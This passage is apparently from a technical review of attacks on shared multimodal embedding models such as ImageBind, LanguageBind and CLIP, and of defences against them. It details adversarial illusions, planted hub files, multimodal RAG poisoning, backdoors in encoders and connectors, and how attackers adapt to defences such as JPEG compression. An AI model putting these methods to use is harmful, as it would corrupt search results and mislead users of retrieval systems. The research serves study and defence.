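The results for trained pairs support this. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered ImageNet photographs so that ImageBind matched them to toxic comments, by reducing the squared distance between the two embeddings. They tried all 992 comments in a collection, each one to three tokens (words or parts of words) long, and succeeded every time. They made 68 versions of one strawberry photograph that look the same, but ImageBind matched each to a different comment. In another example, altered pictures of a stop sign, a road junction,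 a bridge, a building and a tunnel were all matched to "speed limit 70".

Salman and colleagues set no fixed limit on how much an image could change. The largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.09 (about 23/255) for one-token comments and 0.03 for three-token comments. They counted an attack as successful when ImageBind itself chose the comment as the best label. They argue that any system built on the embeddings would treat the altered image the same way, but GapAttack's results suggest that this claim is too strong, since a captioner may handle an embedding close to text embeddings badly.

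LanguageBind was trained to link sounds, thermal images and photographs directly with text, but these links are just as fragile. In Lu's tests with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 14.3% on sounds, from 81.7% to 21.2% on thermal images and from 74.1% to 2.8% on photographs.

If developers trained directly on the missing pairs of sound and text, the sentence about the bridge would lead to the right audio more often, so the attack on the app would work better. This strengthens the objection, because replacing an emergent link with a trained one can increase the reach of an attack. Only separate embedding spaces, or software that treats the embeddings as untrusted input, would remove the route altogether.

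### Routes that nobody tested

The objection is right about the mechanism but leaves out how developers find out what their systems can do. A developer who trains a model on sound and text knows the two are linked and has a reason to test that link. Emergent alignment also creates links that nobody planned, which developers may not know to test.

Detic is an object detector that finds things in pictures by comparing them with the CLIP embeddings of their names. Girdhar and colleagues replaced those embeddings with ImageBind's embeddings of 400 sounds, without retraining anything. Given a bark, the detector then found the dog in a picture. The swap let recordings control a detector built for written names. An altered recording could presumably make it look for the wrong object, though Girdhar and colleagues didn't test that.

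Girdhar and colleagues also combined modalities by adding embeddings. For example, a picture of fruit combined with birdsong retrieved pictures of birds among fruit. Each input contributes half of such a query, so an altered sound could add a false meaning to an unaltered picture. They warn that a joint embedding may create "unintentional associations" and describe ImageBind as a research prototype that isn't ready for real applications.

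Robustness tests have not kept up with these possibilities. Testing only the pairs ImageBind was trained on would cover five combinations and miss ten. Liao and colleagues' benchmark covers six modalities, including audio and 3D point clouds, but its attacks all target classification, where the model compares each input with a fixed reference point for each class. It therefore doesn't measure attacks from sound to depth, or from motion to thermal images. More generally, safety checks on one modality can miss content that arrives through another, and *SoundBreak* (2026) describes attacks through a single modality of a multimodal system as largely unexplored.

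Untested routes are dangerous only if some system uses them, and at present most of ImageBind's unpaired combinations align too poorly to be useful. They can become useful without any change to the encoders. Guo and colleagues' scoring method raised ImageBind's results for text and thermal images from 7.7% to 74.9% without altering the stored embeddings. A developer who tested that combination with cosine similarity might reasonably have ignored it, but a later change to the search software would have made it work for both ordinary users and attackers.

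## Can one planted file or poisoned training pair affect several modalities?

An adversarial illusion ties one altered input to one target. An attacker who can add files to a search collection may instead want a single file that comes up for thousands of unrelated searches. Someone who can tamper with the training data, or with an encoder before its release, can plant a hidden rule that applies to any input carrying a certain mark. Researchers have made these last two attacks work in shared embedding spaces, but mostly for one pair of modalities at a time.

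### Why a few points are close to everything

Hubness is the tendency for a few points in a high-dimensional space to be near neighbours of very many others. In a search engine, a hub is an item that keeps turning up for queries unrelated to it.

Hubs arise near the centre of the data. As in attacks aimed at many captions at once, an item's average cosine with a set of queries is highest when it points towards their mean. Such an item is slightly closer to every query than a typical item is. In two or three dimensions this rarely matters, because a much closer match usually exists. In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated points are all about equally far from one another, so being slightly closer can rank an item above most others.

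The modality gap makes the head start larger, because text query embeddings crowd into one region. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) found that a random text in ImageBind has an average cosine similarity of 0.219 with other texts. The best average any single item could reach is the square root of that, about 0.47, and they measured 0.454 for the centre of the queries. Images and their own captions average 0.311. An image embedded at the centre of the captions would therefore be closer to a typical caption than the picture it describes is.

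A random image has an average cosine similarity of 0.014 with texts. Ordinary images are therefore far from that centre, so the attacker has to move one there.

### One picture for 21,000 searches

Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this with the same kind of perturbation that produces illusions. They computed the centre of the embeddings of 100 random COCO captions, then altered a picture within a budget of 16/255 to bring its embedding close to that centre. The altered picture's average cosine similarity with the captions was 0.392. They added the picture to a gallery of 5,000 images and searched with all 25,000 captions.

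Each image in the gallery has five captions, so a perfect search engine would rank each image first five times. The strongest natural hub ranked first 102 times, while the altered image ranked first 21,136 times.

They repeated the attack with 100 different starting files for each kind of search. The table shows how often the planted file ranked first or among the first ten.

| Search | Model | First | First ten |
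|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to image (5,000 images) | ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Caption to image | AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Caption to image | OpenCLIP ViT | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| Caption to image | OpenCLIP ResNet | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Caption to sound (816 recordings) | ImageBind | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Caption to sound | AudioCLIP | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| Image to image (200 bird photographs) | ImageBind | 5.5% | 87.7% |
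| Image to image | OpenCLIP ViT | 4.1% | 90.7% |

Image-to-image searches were the hardest to attack, probably because a photograph matches another photograph of the same species much better than any picture matches a caption. The first-ten figures for these searches overstate the danger, since ten results make up 5% of a gallery of 200. With OpenCLIP's ViT model, the planted picture came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

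The planted recordings worked about as well in ImageBind, where the alignment between sound and text is emergent, as in AudioCLIP, where it is trained. As with illusions, though, the two audio budgets aren't comparable.

A hub takes first place but leaves the rest of the ranking almost intact. With a hub present in ImageBind, the right picture came first for 10.9% of captions, down from 48.4%, but was still in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%. Someone who scans a page of results can therefore usually still find the right picture, but software that uses only the top result will usually get the attacker's file.

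### Hubs for one subject, and hubs made with less knowledge

A picture returned for every query is easy to notice, so Zhang, Suya and colleagues also made hubs for single subjects by taking the centre of a narrower set of captions. Hubs aimed at all captions containing a chosen word were the top result for 28.6% of those captions and for only 0.2% of captions in general. Hubs aimed at a cluster of captions with related meanings were the top result for every caption in the cluster, but also for 8.6% of captions overall.

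In these tests the attacker had a sample of the real queries. When the researchers replaced that sample with captions from other collections, general hubs made with video descriptions came first for 35.8% of COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs made with descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for hubs made with captions about birds. Hubs for clusters of related captions did much better, at 72 to 97%. That comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because the researchers found the clusters by pooling the substitute captions with the real ones.

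The attacker also needs the encoder or a closely related one. Hubs made with the three other models ranked first for 76.9% of captions in ImageBind, which shares its image encoder with one of the three, but for less than 1% in AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet model. When the attacker could only query the encoder, with 100,000 queries per hub, the hubs ranked first for at most 5% of captions.

The test closest to a deployed system used an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application runs on a private variant of CLIP. Hubs made with OpenCLIP ranked first in 7.5% of searches and in the top five in 31.7%. But it is a tutorial application, and the researchers filled it with the same 200 bird photographs, so the result is weak evidence about a live service with millions of items.

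Zhang, Suya and colleagues write that their attack compromises retrieval in all modalities simultaneously, but they tested each hub against queries of only one modality. Whether one file could be retrieved for, say, both caption and recording queries depends on how far apart the two groups of queries are. Suppose their centres are at right angles and the recordings are as tightly grouped as the captions. The best position for a hub is then halfway between the centres, where its average cosine with each group falls from 0.454 to 0.454/√2, or 0.32. That is still about the level of a genuine match between an image and its caption, though a real perturbation would fall somewhat short of it. A hub for two modalities therefore seems possible but less reliable, and a third modality would lower the cosine to 0.26.

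### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a planted file becomes part of the evidence a language model uses to write its answer. Zhang, Suya and colleagues left this case to future work, but the attack by Ju and colleagues, mentioned earlier, comes close to it.

The system they attacked has 481,782 records, each a picture with a caption, and represents each record by the sum of its picture and caption embeddings. When a user asks a question about a photograph, the software adds the embeddings of the photograph and the question, then passes the three records closest to that sum to a model that reads images and text. The attack moves a planted picture's embedding towards the combined query while keeping its automatically generated caption accurate. A reviewer would find an unremarkable picture with a correct description.

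The attack succeeded 78% of the time when the attacker knew the question in advance and planted three pictures for it, enough to fill all three places. When the question was reworded, 84.4% of the successful attacks still worked. Ju and colleagues also averaged the queries on each of 25 subjects and aimed pictures at those averages, in effect making hubs for those subjects. With 75 planted pictures, or 0.016% of the collection, they spoiled 51.6% of the eligible answers.

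An attack can spoil an answer without making the model give a false one chosen by the attacker. In one example, the model first identified a grape species correctly, then answered "Unknown" once the planted pictures had displaced the useful record. Attackers who want a particular false answer have usually planted text as well. In PoisonedEye and MM-PoisonRAG, according to Ju and colleagues, the picture gets the record retrieved and the text misleads the model.

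Most attacks of this kind assume the attacker knows the users' questions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) drops that assumption for systems that retrieve medical images and reports, making the attack more realistic for a public service.

The number of records the model receives should also matter. A single hub takes only one place and most of the genuine records keep theirs, so a model that reads ten records still has good evidence to weigh against the hub. If the model reads only three records, three planted pictures may leave it with no such evidence.

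### Triggers learned in training

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen result whenever an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Models like CLIP are exposed to poisoning because their training pairs come from the web, largely unchecked. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such models on data that included some pictures with false captions. Three false pairs among 3 million made a model give one particular picture the attacker's label 40% of the time. A backdoor, which has to work on any picture, succeeded half the time when the trigger was a small patch and about 300 pictures (0.01%) had false captions. The cosine similarity of two unrelated pictures in these models was normally about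 0.1, but it rose to 0.78 when both had the patch.

Contrastive training can fit a false picture-caption pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis wanted the picture's embedding to move, so they paired the picture with many different captions for the same label, because moving one picture's embedding is easier than moving those of all the captions.

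An attacker who controls the encoder doesn't need to poison any data. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) retrained a clean image encoder to give any picture containing a trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference picture of the attacker's choice, such as a stop sign, and to leave the embeddings of all other pictures unchanged. Classifiers that other people later built on the encoder treated pictures with the trigger like the reference picture. In one test, the trigger worked 99% of the time on a traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy on clean pictures usually fell by less than one percentage point. The method also worked on OpenAI's CLIP encoder.

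Newer backdoors are more reliable and harder to remove. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a 99.99% success rate after poisoning 0.3% of the training pairs, and the effect survives further training on clean data. The trigger resembles a QR code, which attracts little attention on a poster or package, and it still worked 65% of the time in physical tests. However, the paper assumes an attacker who may control the training itself. Detection has also improved. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports a method that cut the success rate of seven other attacks on CLIP to 0%.

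A backdoor that works on one task can fail on another. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, took five backdoored versions of CLIP and used each in several ways. Three of them, including BadEncoder, gave the attacker's result almost every time in image classification but only 0.01% of the time in image-text retrieval. The classification backdoor remained when the researchers combined the poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder, but disappeared when they combined a clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder. The backdoor is evidently in one encoder, and a task is exposed only if it uses that encoder in a way the backdoor can affect.

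### Do new modalities inherit a compromised anchor?

Several designs depend on an encoder that someone else trained. ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's frozen image encoder, and Girdhar and colleagues describe that encoder's embeddings as central to the emergent alignment of the other modalities. *ULIP* (2022) freezes an image encoder and a text encoder and trains only a third, for 3D shapes. If the frozen encoder contained a backdoor, would the new modalities inherit it?

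No one appears to have published a test of whether a trigger works across modalities after the anchor of an ImageBind-type model is compromised and new encoders are fitted to it. The following is therefore an untested inference from how BadEncoder and ImageBind work.

Write g for the clean image encoder and g′ for the tampered one. BadEncoder aims for

g′(x) ≈ g(x) for an ordinary picture x

g′(x with trigger) ≈ g(r) for the attacker's reference picture r

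Suppose engineers now train a sound encoder f on ordinary video. None of the frames contains the trigger, so the frozen embeddings are almost the same as those of the clean encoder, and f turns out almost the same too. It learns no trigger of its own, and no special noise will set off the backdoor. But the sounds that belong with r now lie near g(r), so

cos(f(sound), g′(x with trigger)) ≈ cos(f(sound), g(r))

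A picture of a kitchen that contains the trigger would match the same recordings as the reference picture. The trigger would therefore affect matching with the new modality, though the new modality would have no trigger of its own. Even this may not happen, since Xiang and colleagues found triggers that worked in classification but failed in retrieval between images and text, which had been paired in training.

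The outcome could be worse if the trigger also appears in the video frames, because the sound encoder would then learn to place the accompanying sounds near g(r). If marked frames always came with a siren, the embeddings of sirens in general could drift towards the attacker's meaning. The encoder would have no such pattern to learn if the marked frames came with all sorts of sounds.

Work on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, makes it plausible that one planted file or poisoned pair could affect several modalities. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), students picked up a teacher's backdoor from text data in which the trigger appeared only occasionally. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found the same with image triggers, even when teacher and student had different vision encoders. In both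 cases, though, the student received the same marked inputs as its teacher, whereas a sound encoder receives only the sound that goes with the marked picture.

Emergent alignment plays a larger part when the false pairs are in the training data for a new modality. ImageBind's image encoder is frozen, so false pairs of sounds and frames can change only the sound encoder. Suppose the sound encoder learns from them to place any recording with a certain click near pictures of dogs. The word "dog" is also close to those pictures, so a written search for dogs might return the marked recordings, even though the attacker changed no text. This attack is also untested, and it should work only as well as sound and text align in general.

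### Evidence from related systems

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, ran an experiment much like the missing one, in models that answer questions about speech. They took a speech encoder with a backdoor triggered by the click of a typewriter, froze it and trained the rest of the system on clean data. The success rate of a backdoor that made the system output a false transcript fell from 99.2% to 0%, while that of one that made it describe every speaker as angry fell from 93.7% to 63.5%. Clean training of the later parts can remove a trigger's effect or leave much of it in place, depending on the task. A system that only compares embeddings has no later parts that could remove the effect.

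PandaGPT and NExT-GPT pass ImageBind's embeddings through a connector, a small network that converts them into input for a language model. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on systems that use ImageBind. The researchers poisoned only the connector, using variants of a single example from one modality, and left ImageBind unchanged. They then perturbed inputs of other modalities until the connector's output resembled its output for the poisoned example. When the poisoned example was an image, altered sounds made PandaGPT produce the attacker's sentence 99.2% of the time. When it was a sound, altered images did so 74.5% of the time.

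The backdoor doesn't spread by itself, because unaltered inputs never set it off. It also may not be necessary. When the researchers attacked PandaGPT with a clean connector, by perturbing each input directly towards the same sentence, they succeeded with 98.5% of sounds and 81.5% of images. For sounds, the poisoned connector added less than one percentage point. The poisoned connector's main advantage is that the attacker can prepare the inputs offline, without access to the deployed system. The text results, above 90%, come from altered embeddings rather than sentences someone could type.

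Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, got a similar result in multimodal language models that don't use ImageBind. They took a model with a backdoor that responds to a certain word and altered an image so that part of it had nearly the same internal vector as that word. The image then triggered the backdoor, although nobody had poisoned any images. Again, the attacker had to know the trigger and craft the input.

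Without such crafting, backdoors often stay mainly in one modality. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) tested triggers planted through images on text, and triggers planted through text on images. Many versions lost 10 to 50% of their success. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that vision-language models trained on a trigger with a visual part and a written part relied mostly on the written part. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found the same in image generators.

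That preference for text could matter for models with a text anchor, such as Omni-Embed-Mini. Xiang and colleagues built a version of CLIP with only the text encoder compromised. A query for one class that contained the trigger behaved like a query for the attacker's class 99.1% of the time. In searches of COCO, the trigger raised the share of queries that returned a target image first by 52.5 percentage points. If other encoders had learned to match the same text embeddings, one query containing the trigger could presumably redirect searches for sounds and videos as well as images.

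## Which defences work?

JPEG compression destroys most adversarial illusions. It discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of what an attacker changes in a picture. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their illusions before giving them to ImageBind, the share it matched to the attacker's label fell from 100% to 5%.

An attacker who expects compression can allow for it. JPEG's rounding makes it hard to calculate how each pixel affects the result, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when optimising their images.

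| Image | ImageBind, success | Cosine with target | AudioCLIP, success | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary illusion | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary illusion, compressed | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
| Adapted illusion | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| Adapted illusion, compressed | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

Compression still weakens the attack. The adapted illusions are only about half as close to their targets as ordinary ones, though on ImageBind they remain closer than a typical genuine match (0.29). That is close enough to fool a classifier but may not be enough to fool a generator, which these tests didn't cover.

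Some attacks with a larger budget survive compression without being adapted to it. Sawai and Zhou allowed changes of 32/255, twice the budget above. Compression cut GapAttack's average success rate with a captioner from 45% to 23% across five levels of closeness, and that of ordinary illusions from 39% to 23%. At the level where each attack did best after compression, GapAttack still succeeded 35% of the time and ordinary illusions 31%.

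### Comparing a picture with altered copies of itself

One defence compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of altered copies, such as a flipped or slightly blurred version. The embedding of a clean photograph should change little, but an illusion depends on exact pixel values, so its embedding moves a long way. Zhang and colleagues tested six alterations on ImageBind. Clean photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with their altered copies, compared with 0.37 for illusions. Illusions adapted to survive JPEG compression reached 0.78, close enough to the clean photographs that the researchers consider the defence defeated.

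The detailed figures are more encouraging. After JPEG compression, clean photographs score 0.88 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and adapted illusions score 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.80 would catch about 80% of the adapted illusions and wrongly flag 2 or 3% of the photographs. On AudioCLIP, a horizontal flip separates the two groups almost completely (0.97 against 0.71).

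But these illusions were designed to survive compression, not to evade the check. An attacker could also optimise for similarity between the picture and its flipped copy, which would probably narrow the difference.

Keeping an illusion near other images, as GapAttack does, helps the attacker very little here. Sawai and Zhou compared images with altered copies of themselves and measured an average similarity of 0.38 for GapAttack illusions and 0.32 for ordinary ones, both at a cosine of 0.7 with the target. Clean photographs averaged 0.91.

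### Rebuilding the picture

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposes rebuilding each picture before the encoder processes it. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of neural network, compresses the picture into a short code, adds a little random noise to the code and reconstructs the picture from it. The reconstruction tends to keep what ordinary pictures have in common and lose the attacker's changes. The method makes ten reconstructions, runs the downstream system on each and takes the most common answer.

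In the main test, BindDiffusion generated a picture from each ImageBind embedding and a separate classifier labelled it.

| Defence | Attacker's label, illusions | True label, illusions | True label, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Slight rotation and shift | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| VAE, one reconstruction | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, vote over ten | 0% | 43% | 46% |

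Every defence in the table blocks the attacker's label, so the new method's advantage is in recovering the correct label. Most of that advantage comes from voting over ten reconstructions, since a single reconstruction does slightly worse than JPEG compression. Akbarian and colleagues gave only the reconstruction methods ten attempts, and a vote over ten random rotations might have done about as well.

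Relying on a vote also limits where the method is useful. Software can count votes for labels, but a database that stores one embedding per picture produces no labels to count. When the output was a written description, extra reconstructions made no significant difference. Reconstruction takes less than 2% of the pipeline's running time, but voting over ten reconstructions requires running the downstream system ten times.

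The paper assumes that the attacker can't optimise through the VAE, but in one experiment the attacker could, with up to 3,000 steps per picture. No attack reached the required cosine of 0.8 with the target, and most stayed below 0.19. Without the VAE defence, attacks usually reached 0.8 in under 1,000 steps. The 0.8 requirement is strict, since attacks on the undefended generator first succeeded at an average cosine of 0.52, but 0.19 is far below that too.

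This is the best result so far for a defence against an informed attacker, but it isn't conclusive. Akbarian and colleagues think the attack failed because the VAE disrupts the attacker's calculation of how to change each pixel. JPEG's rounding did the same until Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an approximation. The VAE experiment doesn't include an attack that uses a similar approximation of the VAE, or one that averages over many random reconstructions.

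Reconstructing images may be more useful for detecting illusions than for cleaning them. According to the supplement to *Breaking the Illusion*, clean photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with their reconstructions, compared with 0.15 for illusions. The gap is wider than with the six simpler alterations, but these illusions weren't adapted to the defence.

### Training encoders to resist

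Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder instead of the input. A leading method for CLIP, called FARE, needs neither labels nor captions. It attacks each training image x within a budget ε and trains a new encoder f′ to give the attacked image z the embedding that the original encoder f gave the clean one:

minimise the largest ‖f′(z) − f(x)‖² over all z with |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i

If all embeddings have length 1, then for any other embedding t

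|f′(z) · t − f(x) · t| ≤ ‖f′(z) − f(x)‖

A small distance on the right therefore protects the image's similarity to everything else in the space. t can be a sentence, or a sound or depth map that nobody paired with text.

Lu applied FARE separately to LanguageBind's image, sound, thermal and video encoders, leaving the text encoder frozen. The full method, RLBind, adds a second stage that trains on attacked examples with their correct labels and penalises any change an attack makes to an input's similarities with the class names. The table shows the accuracy of the versions trained at a budget of 4/255, both without an attack and under an attack at that budget.

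| Input | LanguageBind | With FARE | With RLBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.1% / 2.8% | 76.0% / 21.1% | 77.4% / 33.0% |
| Sounds | 94.8% / 14.3% | 83.8% / 14.5% | 92.5% / 18.0% |
| Thermal images | 81.7% / 21.2% | 62.5% / 48.8% | 85.0% / 85.0% |
| Video | 42.7% / 0.1% | 32.1% / 23.8% | 51.6% / 32.6% |

Results improved substantially for images and video but hardly at all for sounds. The thermal test had only two classes, so FARE's 48.8% is about chance. RLBind's 85% apparently rests on 20 thermal images, because Lu tested the second stage on at most ten examples per class. Lu also trained RLBind on labelled examples from the same datasets used to test it, so its scores without an attack are no longer zero-shot.

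On images, most of the improvement came from training on attacked, labelled images. Lu credits much of the improvement to preserving similarities across modalities, but removing that part of the training lowered image accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255 only from 33.0% to 32.6%. Updating all of the image encoder's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, raised accuracy under attack to 57.5%. But 4/255 is a quarter of the budget used in many of the illusion experiments.

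Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to make multimodal encoders significantly less accurate on ordinary inputs. FARE lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points on sounds, thermal images and video, but did not lower it significantly on images.

Liao and colleagues used less compute by leaving UniBind's encoders frozen and training a small network after each one to correct the embeddings of attacked inputs. Some of their reported accuracies are implausibly high. One version classified 74.5% of clean thermal images correctly, but 98.6% of images attacked at 8/255. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack can't raise accuracy.

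The likely explanation is that the test attacks targeted the original encoder, not the defended system. With two classes, an attack on a picture of a person always pushes it towards "background", so the added network could learn to infer the right answer from the perturbation. On ImageNet photographs, where this inference is much harder, one version raised accuracy at 2/255 from 4.0% to only 14.5%.

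### Does protecting the anchor protect the rest?

Hardening ImageBind's image encoder would protect against altered pictures in comparisons with any other modality, as long as clean pictures kept nearly the same embeddings. It wouldn't protect against altered sounds, which go through their own encoder. Likewise, LanguageBind's anchor is text, and an attack on a recording succeeds without affecting the text encoder, so Lu had to harden the other encoders one by one.

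Engineers could also harden the image encoder first and then train a new sound encoder to match it. There is little reason to expect the sound encoder to be resistant too, because contrastive training doesn't limit an encoder's sensitivity to small changes in its input. None of these studies tested this approach.

They also didn't measure what hardening does to emergent scores. Lu compared every input with class names, a pairing LanguageBind was trained on. By the inequality above, if hardening moves a clean thermal image's embedding by a distance d, its cosine with any other embedding can change by as much as d. In ImageBind, thermal images match their correct label by a margin of only 0.02 on average, so a shift of a few hundredths in the wrong direction could erase it. A shift that affects all candidates equally would do no harm. But FARE lost 19 points on thermal images in a pairing LanguageBind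 was trained on, which suggests that harmful shifts do occur.

### Why no single limit is enough

Certified robustness would replace testing with a proof that changing each pixel value by up to δ can't move the embedding by more than γ. Existing certificates are for classifiers with a fixed task, so they don't apply directly to an encoder whose embeddings may be used for any task.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that no value of δ would be right. They show that one change of more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaves a picture looking much the same, while another change of less than 0.3 makes it look like something else. If δ is below 0.3, an attacker can use larger changes that people still accept as the same picture. If δ is above 0.3, the certificate forces the encoder to give visibly different pictures similar embeddings.

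The argument rules out a perfect limit, but a smaller one could still be useful. A budget of 16/255 is about 0.06, a fifth of 0.3. A certificate at that level would stop the illusions in most of these experiments and force attackers to make larger changes, which are usually easier to notice.

γ may be the harder problem. In ImageBind, a photograph's cosine similarity to its true label is only about 0.20 higher than to a random false one. Random captions have an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and two text embeddings with that similarity are 1.25 apart. Moving the image embedding by 0.20/1.25, or 0.16, away from the true label and towards the false one would therefore cancel the lead. A useful certificate would have to guarantee that the embedding moves less than that.

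### Closing the modality gap

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that a large gap makes a model more sensitive to random noise. Suppose y is an image's embedding, measured from the midpoint between two captions' embeddings, and w is the first caption's embedding minus the second's. The image matches the first caption better if w · y is positive. Noise η in the captions changes this score by η · y, which is typically larger when a large gap makes y longer.

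The gap is roughly perpendicular to the differences between captions, so moving the image along it towards the captions shortens y but leaves w · y nearly the same. If y has a length of 0.8 along the gap and 0.3 in other directions, its total length is 0.85. Closing the gap reduces that length to 0.3 and the typical effect of the noise by about 65%.

Chowers and colleagues shift one modality's stored embeddings without retraining anything. In tests, this made several image-text models more resistant to random noise and to rounding of the embeddings, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The models also answered questions about pictures more accurately when the wording changed.

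None of these tests involved an attacker, and the theory suggests the shift wouldn't stop illusions in classification. Chowers and colleagues prove that moving all the text embeddings by the same vector, at right angles to the differences between them, never changes which text is nearest to an image. The proof holds for any image embedding, including one an attacker has chosen, so a false label that ranked first before the shift still ranks first afterwards.

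Results could differ in searches for pictures, because the shift then moves the illusion too. In the earlier artificial example, the shift is 0.954 (o_T − o_I), where o_T and o_I are the offsets of text and images. It moves a real picture of a dog exactly onto the word "dog", but it moves an illusion that was already at "dog" 1.35 away. This defence is untested, and an attacker who knew about the shift could imitate a real picture of a dog instead, as CrossFire does.

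### Finding planted files

Hubs are easier to detect than ordinary illusions because they have to appear in many searches to be useful. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner that runs many trial searches and counts how often each stored item appears near the top. It compares each count with the median, which a few extreme hubs can't distort as they would an average. It also measures how widely an item's appearances are spread over n groups of related searches:

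spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log n

Here p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from group c. The spread is 0 if all the appearances come from one group and 1 if they come equally from every group. A picture of a parrot should score low, and a general hub should score close to 1.

In tests, the scanner ranked 90% of planted hubs among the most suspicious 0.2% of items, and all of them among the top 0.4%. In a collection of a million items, 0.2% still means 2,000 to check. The scanner can use stored items as test queries, but in a shared space, a picture designed to match written captions may rarely appear in the results when the queries are other pictures, so real captions are safer.

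A hub aimed at one subject is harder to find because the number of times it is retrieved across all subjects may look normal. Habler and colleagues scanned each subject separately and found all the targeted hubs that the general scan had missed. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) instead checks items as they enter the database, since a hub can do damage between periodic scans. In its tests, checking by subject was not reliably better than a general check. The two studies used different attacks and data, so it is still unclear how much checking by subject helps.

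These scans can't reliably find backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears. Backdoors need separate methods, such as the one in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*.

### Fewer inputs and a second opinion

Developers can also restrict which modalities a system accepts. An image generator that takes ImageBind embeddings could reject those that come from sounds, which would prevent an altered recording from producing a false picture. But the software must track which encoder produced each embedding, because the vector itself isn't labelled. Rejecting text would not help, since illusions also work on apps that don't accept text.

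A defender could also check a match with an unrelated encoder. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this as a defence, but their transfer experiments suggest how well it might work. AudioCLIP or OpenCLIP's ResNet model would have exposed the illusions made with ImageBind alone, but usually not those made with both OpenCLIP models. A second encoder therefore helps most if the attacker can't guess which one it is. Even then, attacks can transfer, as Jia and colleagues showed with commercial chat models.

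Emergent pairs are harder to check with a second, independent encoder. For sound and text, a developer could use CLAP, but CLAP is so much better than ImageBind at matching the two that it might as well replace it. For a pair such as thermal images and motion readings, there may be no independent encoder, because the scarcity of paired data that makes emergent alignment attractive also makes such an encoder hard to train.
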